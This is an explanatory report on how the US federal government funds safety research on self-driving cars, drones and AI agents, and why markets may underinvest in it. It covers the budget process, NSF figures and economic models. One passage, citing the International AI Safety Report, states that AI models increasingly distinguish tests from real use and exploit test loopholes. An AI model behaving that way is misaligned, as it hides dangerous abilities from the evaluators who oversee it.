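# Federal funding for research on deploying autonomous systems safely

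## What is research on safe deployment, and how does the federal government pay for research?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The United States government pays for research on such systems, both to make them work better and to keep them from hurting people. Nine departments and agencies, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, report research spending on robots and autonomous systems, according to the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy, submits this report to Congress each year.

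Autonomous systems include self-driving cars that carry passengers through a city, drones that deliver parcels to back gardens, and AI agents that work on a company's computers. An AI agent is an AI model that receives a goal and a set of tools and then carries out many steps on its own. For example, an agent asked to pay the month's invoices might read the company's email, look up suppliers in a database and send the payments, with nobody checking each one. A mistake by a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, a drone with a dead motor can fall on one, and an AI agent can pay a fraudster or delete records that other people depend on.

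All three are usually learning-enabled systems, meaning that at least one part got its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The car's vision software, for example, learned to distinguish a child from a mailbox by training on a very large number of labelled pictures. An engineer therefore cannot check it by reading the code line by line, as one might check an elevator's software.

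Deployment means putting a system into real use, where its errors can harm people who did not agree to test it. A self-driving car is deployed when it moves from a closed track to a public street, even if the company calls the trip a test drive, because it could hit a cyclist who never agreed to the test. The AI agent is deployed when it moves from a copy of the company's database to the live one.

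### Safety research, capability research and routine testing

The main aim of safety research is to find, measure, prevent or limit harm. For example, a team that works out how a self-driving car can notice a failed sensor and pull over is doing safety research. A team that teaches the car to drive in snow or finish its trips faster is making it more capable. A technician who puts each new model through the same braking trials before it goes on sale is testing a product, which is necessary but isn't research.

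The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, tells agencies to exclude routine product testing, quality control and the evaluation of ongoing programs from their research figures. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reproduces this rule along with the international standard, under which research must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A braking trial is systematic, but its result applies to only one car. A new method for estimating how often any learned vision system will fail to detect a pedestrian could meet all five conditions, since other companies and regulators could use it too.

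Federal agencies may count building and testing experimental prototypes as research. They may also count the first full-scale demonstration of a system if its designers can realistically expect to refine it afterwards. They may not count routine testing, which matters when comparing public and corporate spending because a company's "safety budget" may include a good deal of it.

The line between safety research and capability research is much less clear. The National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to describe safety research in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, its now-archived announcement of a grant program it ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Developers ordinarily judge a learned system by its score on a fixed set of test examples, which gives limited assurance about conditions the examples leave out. A car might identify vehicles almost perfectly on ordinary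 roads and still fail to see an overturned truck lying across the lane. Because overturned trucks are rare, this failure would hardly change the car's average score.

Checking every possible input is no way out, since NSF considered that difficult and perhaps impossible. It asked researchers instead to:

- generate test data systematically from operating conditions that are realistic but deliberately pessimistic
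- build monitors that catch strange surroundings or strange behaviour, including after deployment
- inspect the internal logic of learned models for faults that tests from the outside would miss.

Anyone claiming that a system met its safety specification had to provide rigorous evidence, either a mathematical proof or an analysis that experiments confirmed.

Yet the same announcement invited methods for improving a model's performance by adapting its internal logic, which most people would call capability research. Some work serves both safety and capability, such as better detection of unfamiliar scenes. If a car's software can detect that the view ahead resembles nothing in its training data, the car can slow down or stop, which makes it safer. But the detector also gives the company a list of scenes to train the car on next, which can probably help it open service in a new city sooner.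 Similarly, an AI agent that recognizes an unusual request and asks a person about it does less damage, and customers will trust it with more work.

Defining safety research by its main aim leaves room for judgment, and two careful officials could classify the same grant differently. Federal budget categories do not try to separate safety research from other research. The National Science and Technology Council's category for robotics and autonomous systems combines work to improve robot perception and planning with work on physical safety and reliability. Its artificial intelligence category covers learning and reasoning as well as the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems. A third category, for networked physical systems (machines whose computers sense and act on the world around them), includes both safety-critical control and urban development. These tables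 therefore give no total for safety research, and any figure for it is an estimate.

### Basic research, applied research and development

Agencies also classify research by how close it is to practical use. Basic research seeks new knowledge of underlying principles with no specific application in view, such as why learned systems fail on inputs unlike their training data. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim, such as finding out how fog affects a car's ability to see pedestrians and what would restore it. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process, such as a prototype monitor that stops a car when its cameras ice over.

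Basic research can take a long time to lead to a product. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2025 for foundational work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) point out that NSF grants supported Barto's research and that all the major AI systems now use the technique. Their paper, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, was written for the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers. Reinforcement learning is a fair example of what long-term public funding can achieve, but the research was on capabilities, so it does not by itself show that public funding improves safety.

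### How a dollar reaches a laboratory

If NSF funds a university laboratory to study how cars can detect unfamiliar scenes, the money starts as part of a budget request. Since the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, agencies have sent their requests to the President, who sends a single consolidated request to Congress. Federal fiscal years start on October 1, so NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), dated April 3, 2026, came about six months before the year it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020) explains that the President's request often influences Congress but does not bind it.

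The next step is authorization, a law that permits a program and often names a sum for it. The House of Representatives adopted a rule in the 1830s that an appropriation needs an earlier authorization. Authorization doesn't provide the money, and Congress can appropriate less than the authorized sum. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized roughly $81 billion for NSF over five years, or about $16 billion a year on average, while Congress appropriated $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, traces this gap back two decades. A 2002 law authorized growth to $9.8 billion, but Congress provided $5.89 billion in the final year. Widder has spent a career advocating for NSF, but these figures are public record.

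Congress provides money through appropriations, which give agencies budget authority, or legal permission to make financial commitments that the Treasury must then pay. Congress passes regular appropriations for the coming year, supplemental ones for needs that arise during the year, and continuing resolutions to keep agencies funded until it finishes the regular bills. One regular bill covers NSF and the Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists about $81 billion for them, NASA, the Justice Department and preparations for the 2030 census. The defense, energy and transportation agencies get their money through other bills, so no single vote sets a budget for the safety of autonomous systems.

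The House and Senate can propose very different amounts. For fiscal 2027, the President requested about $3.96 billion for NSF, House appropriators proposed $7 billion, and Senate appropriators proposed $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. Negotiations were still under way in late November, and the current continuing resolution expires on December 11, 2026.

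Once an agency has its appropriation, it must plan how to spread the money over the year. It then invites proposals. NSF, for instance, has released 12 funding notices in one day, together worth over $1.5 billion. Our laboratory writes a proposal, outside scientists judge it against competing proposals, and if it wins, the agency issues an award. The award is an obligation, which means the agency has committed the money to a recipient. The Treasury's payments, called outlays, follow as the laboratory pays its students and buys its sensors. For a grant of several years, most outlays come after the year of the award. The spendout rate, which is the speed at which budget authority turns into outlays, varies by activity, according to *The Appropriations Process*.

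This is why the amounts requested, enacted and spent for the same agency and year can differ so widely. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 56.9% from the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress enacted $8.75 billion. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that by mid-September, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, NSF had obligated $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier. In October the New York Times found that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress meant for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

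What happens to money that an agency does not commit depends on how long the budget authority lasts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, distinguishes one-year, multiple-year and no-year money (GAO 2005). Quinn notes that NSF did not have to return its unspent funds to the Treasury at the end of fiscal 2026, so some of the withheld money may still reach laboratories, though too late for those that needed it to hire in the spring.

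The total an agency obligates, or commits to spend, doesn't show how many awards it makes or how quickly it makes them. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, committed all its money in fiscal 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards and took longer to make them, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

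In the National Science and Technology Council's supplement, "actual" for 2024 means final budget authority, the amount agencies could commit rather than the amount they paid out. "Estimated" for 2025 means enacted appropriations. The 2026 column shows the President's request, even though the supplement came out in May 2026, after Congress had rejected the proposed cut to NSF. The request for NSF as a whole was less than half of what Congress provided.

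### The agencies and the ways they pay

NSF is the main federal funder of computer science at universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of what the administration now calls the Department of War, runs fixed-term research programs with set technical goals. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The Department of Energy funds physical science and owns national laboratories with some of the world's largest scientific computers. The Department of Transportation regulates road vehicle and aircraft safety and funds transport research. It reports no research money under robotics and autonomous systems, however.

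A grant supports a project that researchers proposed and gives them a fair amount of freedom in how they pursue it. Universities rely largely on grants for research, and about 80% of NSF's money goes to colleges and universities, as Widder (2026) notes in *IMHO*. Under a contract, the government buys specified work and can require the contractor to deliver it. A government laboratory does research with its own staff or through an organization that runs the site, and it can maintain expensive equipment for decades. A prize pays only those who meet a published goal, such as building a drone that lands safely after losing a motor.

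### What people disagree about

The oldest dispute is whether public money is needed at all. Taufer and colleagues doubt that the market alone will support AI ideas that are hard to sell. They are mostly academic computing researchers, whose field would receive much of the money. A sceptic can answer that a company whose cars crash loses customers and lawsuits, so it already has good reason to pay for safety research itself.

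People who accept that the government should help fund this research still disagree about what it should fund. Proving that cars and drones are safe competes for money with learning how to control AI agents, and basic research competes with developing test methods that a regulator could use next year.

The remaining dispute is whether companies do this work better. They have the newest systems, the data from real use and the computing power. Outsiders who want to evaluate a leading AI model need access to the platforms it runs on, and Taufer and colleagues argue that large technology companies have little incentive to give resources to potential competitors. If a company withholds these resources, public money for an outside laboratory buys less than it seems to, unless the funding comes with access.

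## Why might companies pay for too little safety research on their own?

A company that invents a better way to test self-driving cars pays the whole cost, but its competitors may be able to use the method for free. Economists call a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it a spillover. A company has no financial reason to count spillovers when it sets its research budget, so it may turn down a project whose total benefit to everyone would be well worth the cost.

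Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out this argument around 1960, when both had ties to the RAND Corporation, a research organization. They wrote about research in general, and others have since applied their reasoning to safety.

### Nelson and Arrow on research that others can use

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson compared what society gains from a piece of research with what the company paying for it can collect. If a company can predict the result and collect its full value, it will fund about as much research as society would want. Companies can rarely do this with basic research, because its results tend to be useful in ways nobody planned. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera and later noticed that they stayed healthy after a fresh dose that should have killed them. A poultry company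 could have made some money from this, but it could not have charged for the human vaccines that eventually followed. Nelson expected companies with many products to fund more basic research than specialists do, since a surprising result is more likely to help at least one of their products.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect a competitive economy to spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and companies cannot properly insure themselves against failure, because a researcher who gets paid either way has less reason to succeed. Second, other people can copy the result, because a company reveals part of what it knows when it uses that knowledge in a product, and employees who change jobs take more of it with them. Third, a result that cost millions to produce costs almost nothing to use again, so ideally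 everyone would have it for free. But a company that gives the result away cannot earn back the cost of the research, and charging for it means that some people who could have used it go without.

Research is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Arrow thought companies would underinvest most in basic research, which is used mainly in further research. He concluded that reaching the right amount of research would require money from government or another body that does not depend on profits.

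Economists have repeatedly found that research earns more for society than for the company that did it, according to Tassey's *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (2005). A textbook chapter, *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, puts the original inventor's share at one-third to one-half of the total benefit. But Tassey, an economist at NIST, warns that this gap does not by itself prove underinvestment. A company that keeps a third of a very large benefit may still have plenty of reason to do the research. These estimates are also for research in general, and the inventor's share could be higher or lower for safety research.

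### Five companies and one testing method

Suppose five companies make delivery drones, and a new method for testing whether a drone can land after losing a motor would cost $10 million to develop. It would save each company $3 million in crashes and repeated tests, or $15 million in total. But no company would pay for it alone, because that would mean spending $10 million to save $3 million.

The five companies could split the cost, each paying $2 million and coming out $1 million ahead. But if one company stays out and the other four go ahead, it gets its $3 million saving without paying. The four would then pay $2.5 million each and still gain $500,000. If two companies stay out, the remaining three would have to pay $3.33 million each for a saving of $3 million, so they would not go ahead. Every company therefore has a reason to stay out and hope that all the others take part.

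Alternatively, one company could develop the method and sell it. If it charged each of its four competitors $2.5 million, it would recover the full $10 million and keep its own saving as profit. This only works if the company can keep control of the method. Its competitors would want to see the method before paying, but once they had seen it, their engineers might write their own version.

If the government paid the $10 million and published the method, all five companies could use it. The government could instead give one company a little over $7 million on condition that it publish the result. That company would then pay less than the $3 million it saves. Some projects are not worth funding even with spillovers. If the method had only a 60% chance of working, the expected saving would be $9 million, less than the $10 million cost, so the government should not pay for it either.

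### Harm to people who are not customers

So far the example counts only savings to the companies. A falling drone may also hurt someone who is not a customer. Economists call this harm an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on others, so the decision maker does not count it.

Suppose a $5 million study would let a carmaker prevent $8 million worth of injuries, $2 million to its own passengers and $6 million to pedestrians. If the company has to compensate only its passengers, the study would save it $2 million, so it will not pay for the study. If courts also make it compensate the pedestrians, the study would save it $8 million.

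Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that legal liability matters more for accidents that hurt outsiders than for those that hurt customers. A pedestrian, unlike a customer, can't put pressure on a company by taking their money elsewhere. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would gain from some of the policies he recommends but did not fund his research.

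Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm that it could not afford to pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A start-up with $1 billion in assets might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the owners can lose no more than $1 billion, so their expected loss is only $1 million a year. They would refuse to spend $5 million a year to halve the risk, even though this would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year.

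Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage. For AI companies, he considers a claim of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers can cover. He thinks it very unlikely that such a claim would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but plausible that it would bankrupt several of the AI start-ups. His figures are from 2025, and he warns that the start-ups' fortunes could change quickly. A much smaller claim would be enough to bankrupt a small drone maker.

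### Customers who cannot judge safety

Some customers will pay more for a product if they can see that it's safer, which gives its maker a reason to invest in safety. But customers can't easily compare the crash risks of two self-driving taxi services if both rarely crash. In the economic models that Trout reviews, companies take less care when it's harder for customers to see how safe their products are. Customers may also judge the whole industry instead of each company, which lets a careless company benefit from the good reputation of careful ones.

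Even specialists have trouble judging how safe an AI agent is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed general-purpose AI for the second *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A business that compares two AI agents by their test results may therefore learn little about which one will do less damage once it has access to the company's accounts.

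Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government can act too early and lock in rules that do not work, or wait and leave people exposed. Customers probably lack this evidence too, and a developer can hardly charge them extra for reducing a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

This problem is smaller for faults that people notice every day. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often a chatbot invents facts and that reviewers write at length about unreliable computer code. He thinks business customers are worse off because the consequences of using an AI system throughout a company are hard to foresee.

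### Competition that punishes delay

Suppose two companies have each built an AI agent, and each can release it now or spend three more months testing it. If both wait, each earns $100 million. If both release now, accidents put some customers off and each earns $80 million. If only one waits, it earns $50 million and its competitor earns $120 million. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by releasing now, so both release now and earn $80 million instead of $100 million.

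Trout believes that the leading AI companies are in a race of this kind. They still have good reason to fix common faults, because a company whose agent makes fewer mistakes wins customers. But a company that prevents a rare disaster has little to show its customers or investors, because the disaster probably would not have happened that year anyway. Trout's evidence includes news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey by Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey measured researchers' opinions, so it cannot be used to estimate how much safety research the race prevents.

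Competition can also reduce safety research by dividing the market. A $10 million study that saves $1 per taxi trip pays for itself at a company that provides 12 million trips. If two companies share those trips equally, neither can justify the study alone. The evidence is inconclusive. Trout cites one study that found more investment in pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, and a later study that contradicts it.

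In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable AI models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such measures were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. A company can drop a voluntary measure if a competitor gets ahead.

### A model of who pays for a safer AI product

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which competition often increases spending on safety. A provider supplies a large language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the language model in a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such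 errors, for example by collecting more data for safety training.

They make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

Tsoy gives an agency's cost per unit sold as

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

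Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the size of the safety penalty. k is the amount of safety data the agency has, and n is the amount the provider has. The exponent β describes how quickly errors fall as data increases. The provider's data is less relevant to booking trips than the agency's, so Tsoy raises n to the power ρ, a number between 0 and 1.

An agency keeps adding data until one more item would cost more than it saves. If A is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost goes up by one, and λ is the price of one item of data, the agency wants a total of (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) items. If the provider's data covers only part of this total, the agency adds the rest. For example, if the agency wants 100 items and the provider's data is worth 60, it adds 40.

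The agencies may invest more than is best for the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas imply that each agency wants about 53% more safety data than would maximize industry profit. Once the benefit to customers is included, the same agencies invest about 3% less than is best for society. If their services are more alike, they can invest more than is best for society.

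The provider may invest too little in safety. In the basic model, it loses nothing when a chatbot makes a mistake, and it gains from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The provider spends the money before they bargain over the fee, so it bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the gain. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription and has a ρ of 0.5, it invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies also do some training of their own. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the provider to invest more, but each negotiates separately.

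In that case the finished chatbots are just as safe, because each agency makes up the shortfall. But all five agencies now repeat work the provider could have done once. The shortfall can make the chatbots less safe only when the provider does so much safety work that the agencies add none of their own.

Tsoy's model is not based on data. It also leaves out catastrophic accidents and assumes identical firms and a single provider. More importantly for research policy, an agency's own safety work in the model benefits only that agency. In the case of the five drone makers, by contrast, anyone could copy the testing method. Tsoy's results are therefore more useful for understanding how companies improve their own products than for understanding research that competitors can share.

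### The case that companies already have enough reason to pay

A company that sells dangerous robots can expect lawsuits, higher insurance premiums, bad publicity and fewer customers. If safety research saves the company more than it costs, the company will pay for it without help from taxpayers.

The economist Lynne Kiesling accepts that other people may benefit without paying, but argues that anyone who gains enough to cover the cost will still fund the research. As Kiesling (2006) puts it, "If others derive benefit and free ride on you, so what?" Suppose one of the five drone makers is much larger than the others and would save $12 million from the new testing method. It would spend the $10 million, and the four smaller companies would get the method free. A federal grant would only pay the large company for research it was going to do anyway.

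Some economic theory suggests that companies have their own reasons to pay for safety research. If customers know the risks of a product, they will pay less for a dangerous one, so the manufacturer loses money for every risk it leaves in place. The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whom Trout cites, therefore argue that market forces can partly or even completely replace product liability. Tassey adds that companies do research partly to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere, a benefit they get even if everyone else can read their results.

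Private organizations have also solved the problem of shared research without waiting for government. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash and develops better safety technology. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the owners of other plants realized that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants, does research and spreads good practice. Insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb have begun to cover some AI failures.

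Governments make mistakes too. Arrow recognized that officials would find it very hard to determine how much research to buy, and he cited his colleague Charles Hitch's view that government tends to avoid risky projects and to centralize research too much. Public money may also replace private money.

Kiesling's argument does show that the five-firm problem disappears when one company has enough to gain, but that company may still do less research than would be worthwhile. Suppose a more thorough version of the drone test would cost another $4 million, and would save the large company another $3 million and each small company $500,000. The improvement is worth $5 million in total, but the large company will not pay for it because it would save less than it spent. The private institutions also have limits. Trout regards cooperation of the kind the car insurers managed as an exception, and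 the nuclear industry organized itself only after a serious accident, with a federal regulator able to revoke licenses.

### Which research companies have reason to fund

The case against public funding is strongest when a company is fixing its own product. If a company's driverless taxis brake too late for cyclists at dusk, it can reduce its accident claims by finding and fixing the cause. Much of what it learns will be specific to its own cameras and software, so competitors gain little. A grant for this work would mostly save the company money.

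A method for estimating the crash risk of any self-driving car from a limited number of miles is an example of what Tassey calls "infratechnologies", the measurement methods and other technical tools that a whole industry needs for research, production and sales. Many of them become industry standards. He argues that companies invest too little in them because so much of the benefit is shared. Tassey worked for NIST, which develops such tools, but his reasoning follows from Arrow's. A company also cannot keep a test secret if it wants everyone else to accept it as the standard.

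Negative results are probably even harder to fund privately. Suppose a company spends $2 million on a monitor for AI agents and finds it misses most serious errors. If the company says nothing, four competitors may each spend $2 million to learn the same thing. Publishing the result would help those competitors, and an injured customer's lawyer might quote it in court. Arrow thought researchers should choose each next step using everything earlier studies have found, but that companies working separately for profit would not share enough to allow this.

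How new the research is also matters. AI companies have put a great deal of work into refining established techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improves the product they sell now. Trout expects a greater shortage of exploratory research, such as work on AI systems with safety guarantees that a mathematician could check. This research is expensive at the start and may not lead to a product, and if it succeeds, every competitor can learn from it.

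### Grants, liability, regulation and insurance

Research grants are one of several ways to correct these problems, and the others work on different causes.

| Remedy | Problem it corrects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Spillovers | Companies can ignore the results |
| Liability | Harm to people who are not customers | Some companies cannot pay for the harm they cause |
| Regulation | Competition that punishes delay | Regulators need a test they can trust |
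| Compulsory insurance | Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause | The largest disasters are uninsurable |

A grant can pay for a drone safety test that no company would develop alone. It matters who receives the grant. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still held that basic research belongs in universities and public laboratories more than in companies, because those institutions are more used to publishing all their findings. But a drone maker may not use the new test if it delays a launch by three months. A grant for a faster test would at least shorten the delay.

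Liability gives each company more to gain from safety. If courts made the drone makers pay for injuries to bystanders, the new test might save each of them $6 million instead of $3 million. The test would then be worth $30 million to them in total, but no single company would spend $10 million to save $6 million. Liability alone would lead a company to fund the test only if that company's savings rose above $10 million.

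Regulation can end the race between the two AI companies. If the law requires both to test for three months, neither loses customers by waiting. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces investment in safety, but a very strict one can make firms give up the AI model or drive its provider out of the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which would be difficult with AI agents, given what Bengio and colleagues report about testing.

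Compulsory insurance would change the decision of the start-up with $1 billion in assets and a small chance of causing $20 billion of damage. If it had to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be about $20 million a year before the insurer's own costs. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $10 million a year, so a $5 million safety measure would pay for itself. But the insurer would have to be able to tell that the risk had halved, which again depends on measurement methods that companies have little reason to develop alone.

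Trout proposes that Congress or the states require insurance against catastrophic accidents only, in a way that leads the main AI developers to form one specialized insurer that they jointly own. Such an insurer could also deal with spillovers. If the five drone makers shared one, and all the savings from the new test came from lower insured claims, the insurer would save $15 million and could spend $10 million on the test regardless of which company benefited.

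Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. It does not cover deliberate attacks, and no commercial insurer could cover human extinction, which some AI experts consider possible. American nuclear operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they insure, and he writes that public grants remain essential for that research.

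## How much public spending could the benefits justify?

Even if companies leave worthwhile safety research undone, the government still has to decide how much of it to fund. The usual method is to put a dollar value on the harm the research might prevent, multiply it by the chance that the research works, and compare the result with the cost. This is fairly easy for road deaths, which the government counts every year, but much harder for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Estimates of what society should pay to avoid such a catastrophe range from nothing to most of its income.

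### A program to reduce road deaths

About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates vehicle safety.

Federal agencies use the value of a statistical life to put a dollar value on preventing deaths. It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, preventing one death among them on average. A U.S. Coast Guard memo states that such a figure is not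 the price of any particular person's life, and that these sums alone should not decide whether a regulation is justified.

Suppose a research program on self-driving cars brings forward by one year a 1% cut in road deaths. Companies would have achieved the same cut a year later without help, so the program gets credit for only one year of it, or 366 lives. At $14.2 million each, they are worth $5.2 billion. If the program costs $100 million, the chance of success at which it breaks even is

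$100 million / (366 × $14.2 million) = 1.9%

or about 1 in 52. If the benefit came ten years after the spending and the government discounted it by 3% a year, the program would need a 2.6% chance.

A 1% cut in national deaths would be a large effect for a new technology, so these odds are harder to beat than they look. If self-driving cars caused half as many deaths per mile as other cars, they would have to drive 2% of all miles to achieve that cut. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, so 2% is about 66 billion miles a year. A program that brought forward a cut of only 0.1% would need a 19% chance of success. However, the calculation leaves out prevented injuries and car damage, which would make the program worth more.

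Officials would also find it hard to confirm afterwards that the program had worked. Road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025 and by another 2.5% in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Nobody could detect a 1% effect of research in national totals that change this much, so officials would need crash records from the cars that used the research.

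### Jones's model of spending to avoid catastrophe

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of valuation to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is higher than that. Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 of them, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

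Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than GDP per person, which he puts at $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to about 5% of GDP a year. But that assumes spending removes the whole risk, and real spending may remove only a little of it. Jones therefore built a model that also accounts for how much spending reduces the risk.

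A typical person in the model has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which is anything that lowers the risk. At the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the main version, everyone dies with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now and V is the value of the life that follows if the person survives. β is a number slightly below 1 that reduces V because it lies in the future. The person should keep adding to mitigation until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

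u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

On the left is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right is the fall in risk from one more dollar of mitigation, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers at least 0.01 plausible, which means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He takes the risk to be 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year, or about 180 years of consumption. The result is

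0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In an economy of $30 trillion, this would be about $530 billion a year.

All three numbers can change as spending rises, so the full model describes how the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people, and α sets how quickly their spending works. In Jones's baseline, the risk starts at 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

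| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

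### How much depends on effectiveness

The best share of GDP to spend is zero when there is little risk to remove or when spending removes very little of it. Jones's rough rule for identifying these cases is to multiply three numbers: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. In the baseline, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%.

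No data show which of these cases is right. Jones calls his 0.01 plausible but does not estimate it from past research. His simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. The average result of 8.1% therefore depends on ranges he chose. In slides from August 2025, Jones still listed effective ways to reduce the risk as an open question.

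The baseline is also hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of the cost.

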